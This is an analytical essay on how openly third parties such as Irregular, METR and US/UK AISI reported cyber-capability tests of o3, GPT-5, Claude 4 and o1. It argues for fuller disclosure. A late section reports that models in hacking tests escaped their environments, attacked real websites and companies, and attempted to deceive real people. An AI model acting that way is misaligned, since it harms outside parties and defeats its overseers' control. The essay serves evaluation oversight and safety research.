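METR tested o3 and GPT-5 for autonomy rather than hacking, but its work is a useful comparison. It spent 15 days on o3, and OpenAI shared some of OpenAI's internal results. It spent three weeks on GPT-5 and could read the model's reasoning in some assessments. METR published its own full reports, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's summary. Even so, METR noted that if it had found significant risks in GPT-5, the best time to address them would already have passed. The same problem affects any test that an outsider runs shortly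 before release.

### What is known about each test

| Test | Version tested | Time available | Safeguards removed | Hacking results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, o3 | early or final, not disclosed which | not disclosed | not disclosed | scores in the system card, none on Irregular's page |
| Irregular, GPT-5 | gpt-5-thinking, exact version not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed | scores in the system card, none on Irregular's page |
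| Irregular and Anthropic, Claude 4 | final models, for the published scores | not disclosed | in some runs, but apparently not the published ones | system card and Irregular's report, with different totals |
| US and UK institutes, o3 | early or final, not disclosed which | not disclosed | not disclosed | none in the system card |
| US and UK institutes, Opus 4 | a version from before release | not disclosed | not disclosed | none in the system card |

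Irregular hasn't published how long it had to test o3, GPT-5 or Claude 4, which may be the most important omission. In 2026 it described a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, in which it runs at least thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one older model for comparison. If the schedule was similar for these models, Irregular had a few days for work comparable to what METR did in two or three weeks.

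Three days may be enough to run a set of challenges, since computers can make many attempts at once, but it isn't much time to read the failed runs, fix problems with the setup and try again. This is a particular concern for o3, because the verdict depended heavily on Irregular's reading of the runs.

In its account of Irregular's work on o3, OpenAI doesn't indicate whether Irregular had the helpful-only models that OpenAI used in its own tests. Irregular addresses this in one sentence of its later report on GPT-5.6 Sol, saying that the tests didn't include the cyber mitigations used for deployment.

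The o3 results take up part of a page in OpenAI's system card. OpenAI gives the average success rates, the number of challenges solved at each difficulty level and a short description of what went wrong. It doesn't give the number of attempts, the limit on each attempt or the design of the agent. The GPT-5 account adds the limit of 50 turns and a full description of one network challenge, including the intended solution.

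### The government tests of Opus 4

Anthropic writes that US AISI and the UK institute tested Opus 4 before release and independently assessed potential catastrophic risks, including in cybersecurity. It doesn't give the results or say whether the institutes agreed with its own conclusion. It mentions no government test of Sonnet 4.

Anthropic could have written the same passage if the institutes had found Opus 4 weaker or much stronger than Anthropic's own tests suggested, so the passage is not an endorsement. Without the findings, knowing that the tests took place does little to help readers judge the verdict on hacking.

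Anthropic promised the two governments a "minimally redacted" copy of its capabilities report, which the public didn't get. Anthropic's leaders based the release decision on this internal report. One Anthropic team writes it, and a second team reviews and criticises it. Officials could use the copy to check whether the public card left out anything important. This is a real safeguard, although outsiders can't see whether anyone used it or what they concluded.

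AISI's trends report, published that December, didn't fill the gap because it doesn't name the models in its cyber results. AISI says it wanted to show general trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers".

### What the institutes had published about o1

The two institutes had been much more open a few months earlier. In December 2024, they published a joint report on o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, that ran to more than 30 pages and covered hacking, biology and software development (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

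US AISI ran o1 on the 40 Cybench challenges, ten times each, and stopped any attempt that reached 100 messages. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 15 from public sources and 32 private.

| Test | Measure | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI, Cybench | pass@10 | 45% | 35% |
| US AISI, Cybench | average of single attempts | 35% | 30% |
| UK AISI, technical non-expert tasks | pass@10 | 79% | 90% |
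| UK AISI, apprentice tasks | pass@10 | 46% | 46% |

o1 came out ahead in the American tests and level or behind in the British ones. Somebody who saw only one set of results would have got a misleading impression of how o1 compared with its rivals.

The report also describes how the agent worked, which tools it had and how the staff prepared the tests. They first ran the model on a development set of tasks, looked for problems that might be limiting its performance, and adjusted the prompts and environments. They then ran everything, fixed more bugs and ran everything again. US AISI and UK AISI disclosed that their version of o1 lacked some of the safeguards planned for release and had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They warned that a version better optimised for tools might score higher. Specialists from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National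 Security Agency also read transcripts of the American test runs.

This much detail lets a reader do calculations that OpenAI's summary of the o3 tests doesn't allow. The institutes express uncertainty as a standard error, which is the standard deviation across the N tasks divided by √(N − 1). With pass@10, each challenge counts as either 0 or 1, so for a score p the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/(N − 1)) = √(0.45 × 0.55/39) ≈ 0.08.

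o1's score is 45%, give or take about 8 points, and the best comparison model's 35% has nearly the same margin. These ranges overlap, and o1's lead could partly reflect which 40 challenges happen to be in Cybench. Because both models attempted the same challenges, comparing them challenge by challenge would be more precise, and the report includes results for individual tasks. A reader can't calculate a margin for o3's 51% on evasion because OpenAI doesn't state how many evasion challenges there were.

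In the o1 report, the institutes also didn't say how long their "limited period" of access lasted. They reached no verdict and warned readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether o1 was safe to release. The public still got much more detailed evidence about o1 than about o3, although it got a verdict only for o3.

### Reasons for secrecy, and what it hides

Evaluators have good reasons to keep challenges private, since secrecy keeps the solutions out of training data and useful details away from attackers. AISI withholds the details of high-risk tasks "to prevent misuse", and Irregular left technical details out of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol because some of the flaws the model found might still exist in real products. Irregular presumably has a commercial reason as well, since replacing challenges that no longer worked as tests would be expensive.

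None of this justifies hiding how many attempts a model got, how long each attempt could last or how many days the evaluators had. The o1 report gives the number of attempts and their maximum length for the American tests, and the UK institute could publish its results by difficulty level without revealing its 32 private challenges.

Even if the setup were fully disclosed, outsiders couldn't check the difficulty ratings of private challenges. For example, OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 had solved 8 of 14 medium challenges, but the comparison it published in November lists 11 of 17. The obvious explanation is that Irregular added three medium challenges and GPT-5 solved all of them. If GPT-5 had the same chance on the new challenges as on the old ones, that would happen about (8/14)³ ≈ 19% of the time, so it's quite possible. But the new challenges may also have been easier, or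 Irregular may have changed some labels or given the model more attempts. Readers can't tell from OpenAI's published counts which explanation is right.

Scores raise a similar problem, because a challenge that nobody can solve may be either hard or broken. US AISI and UK AISI mention that the American team fixed bugs in some Cybench challenges before using them, which was possible because Cybench is public. With a private suite, only the owner can find such bugs. Irregular's staff know the solutions to their own challenges, which makes an impossible challenge less likely, but a solution that works in principle can still fail on a badly configured machine.

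Outsiders also can't check how Irregular got from the scores to its verdicts, and couldn't even if the challenges were published, because neither Irregular nor OpenAI published a pass mark.

Private tests can be checked without being made public. Experts from outside the testing team can read the transcripts under a confidentiality agreement, much as the two US agencies' specialists did for o1. An evaluator can also disclose an occasional challenge, as Irregular effectively did with the network challenge in the GPT-5 card. Disclosing one of the hard challenges that GPT-5 failed would have been more useful, because the verdict depended on those.

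### More detail in 2026

AISI became much more open in 2026, when it published evaluations of individual models, starting with the Mythos Preview report in April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's average pass rates on expert-level tasks, a kind of comparison AISI had avoided in its trends report: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7.

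Results that name the model also make it easier to notice when a figure changes. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's figure in May was 3 of 10. Because the model is named, readers can see this change and learn how little weight to put on a difference of one success between two models.

Irregular also started to publish more. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Irregular itself gives the number of tasks in each of its three test suites, the number solved, and the average success rates in each skill area.

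### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, AI companies and evaluators disclosed that models had acted on real computer systems during hacking tests. The cases at Irregular and AISI had different causes.

Irregular meant to keep its test environment separate from the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. In one scenario, the name of an invented company matched a real website, and some models attacked the real site as though it were part of the exercise. Irregular estimates that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

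The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed cases from Irregular's tests. Anthropic found its cases in a review of old runs, which it began after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found that models had accessed the systems of three organisations.

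UK AISI, by contrast, allowed internet access on purpose so agents could download tools as a real attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted on the live internet, including attempts to deceive real people. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

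The two evaluators also differed in how much they disclosed. AISI named the models, counted the actions and planned an outside review by METR. Irregular didn't give a total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Some of the criticism is overstated. The version of the post on Irregular's website states that the affected third parties were told, but The Record writes that Irregular didn't say whether it had notified them.

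These incidents show that skilled evaluators can be wrong about what their own test environments allow, and can take months to find out. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest of Anthropic's incidents to April, about three months before the company discovered it. Irregular explains that such incidents are hard to detect partly because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity even when the test goes to plan.

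### Whether this affects the 2025 results

There's no evidence of a similar fault in the 2025 tests. The Claude and OpenAI models that the companies and AISI have named in these incidents are all from 2026, and none is o3, GPT-5 or an original Claude 4 model. But when the evaluators published, UK AISI was still auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour and Irregular's audit was also continuing, so a fault in 2025 remains possible.

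If o3 had internet access that nobody knew about, it could have looked up solutions or downloaded extra tools, which would mostly have raised its score. Its true score would then be lower than the reported one, which would strengthen the reassuring verdict. A model might also waste an attempt on the wrong target, but at the rate Irregular reports, this would hardly change an average score.

In some runs of its test, UK AISI also set up the task prompt wrongly, so the agent believed it couldn't solve the challenge without going outside the permitted scope. A mistake like this can make a capable model fail. If the 2025 tests had similar mistakes, their verdicts would have been too reassuring, because they relied on models failing. Irregular read the failed runs and should have caught the worst cases, but it published too little about that work for anyone else to be sure.

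### What a reader needs to know

A report could include everything on the following list without giving away a challenge. The o1 report covers a good part of it, while OpenAI's summary of Irregular's o3 tests covers very little. To judge a verdict, a reader needs to know:

- who paid for the test, and whether the developer could edit, delay or block the report;
- which version of the model the evaluators tested, and which safeguards they or the developer had removed;
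- how many days the evaluators had, and how much the scores were still rising when they stopped improving the setup;
- how the agent worked, and the limit on each attempt in turns, tokens or time;
- the number of attempts and successes for every challenge, with its skill area and difficulty (a code name is enough to identify it);
- who rated the difficulty, and whether a person has solved each challenge in the same environment that the model used;
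- what internet access the model had, and how the evaluators looked for cheating and configuration mistakes;
- why the failed runs failed, ideally with a sample that somebody outside the testing team has read;
- what result would have led to a different verdict, written down before the test began.
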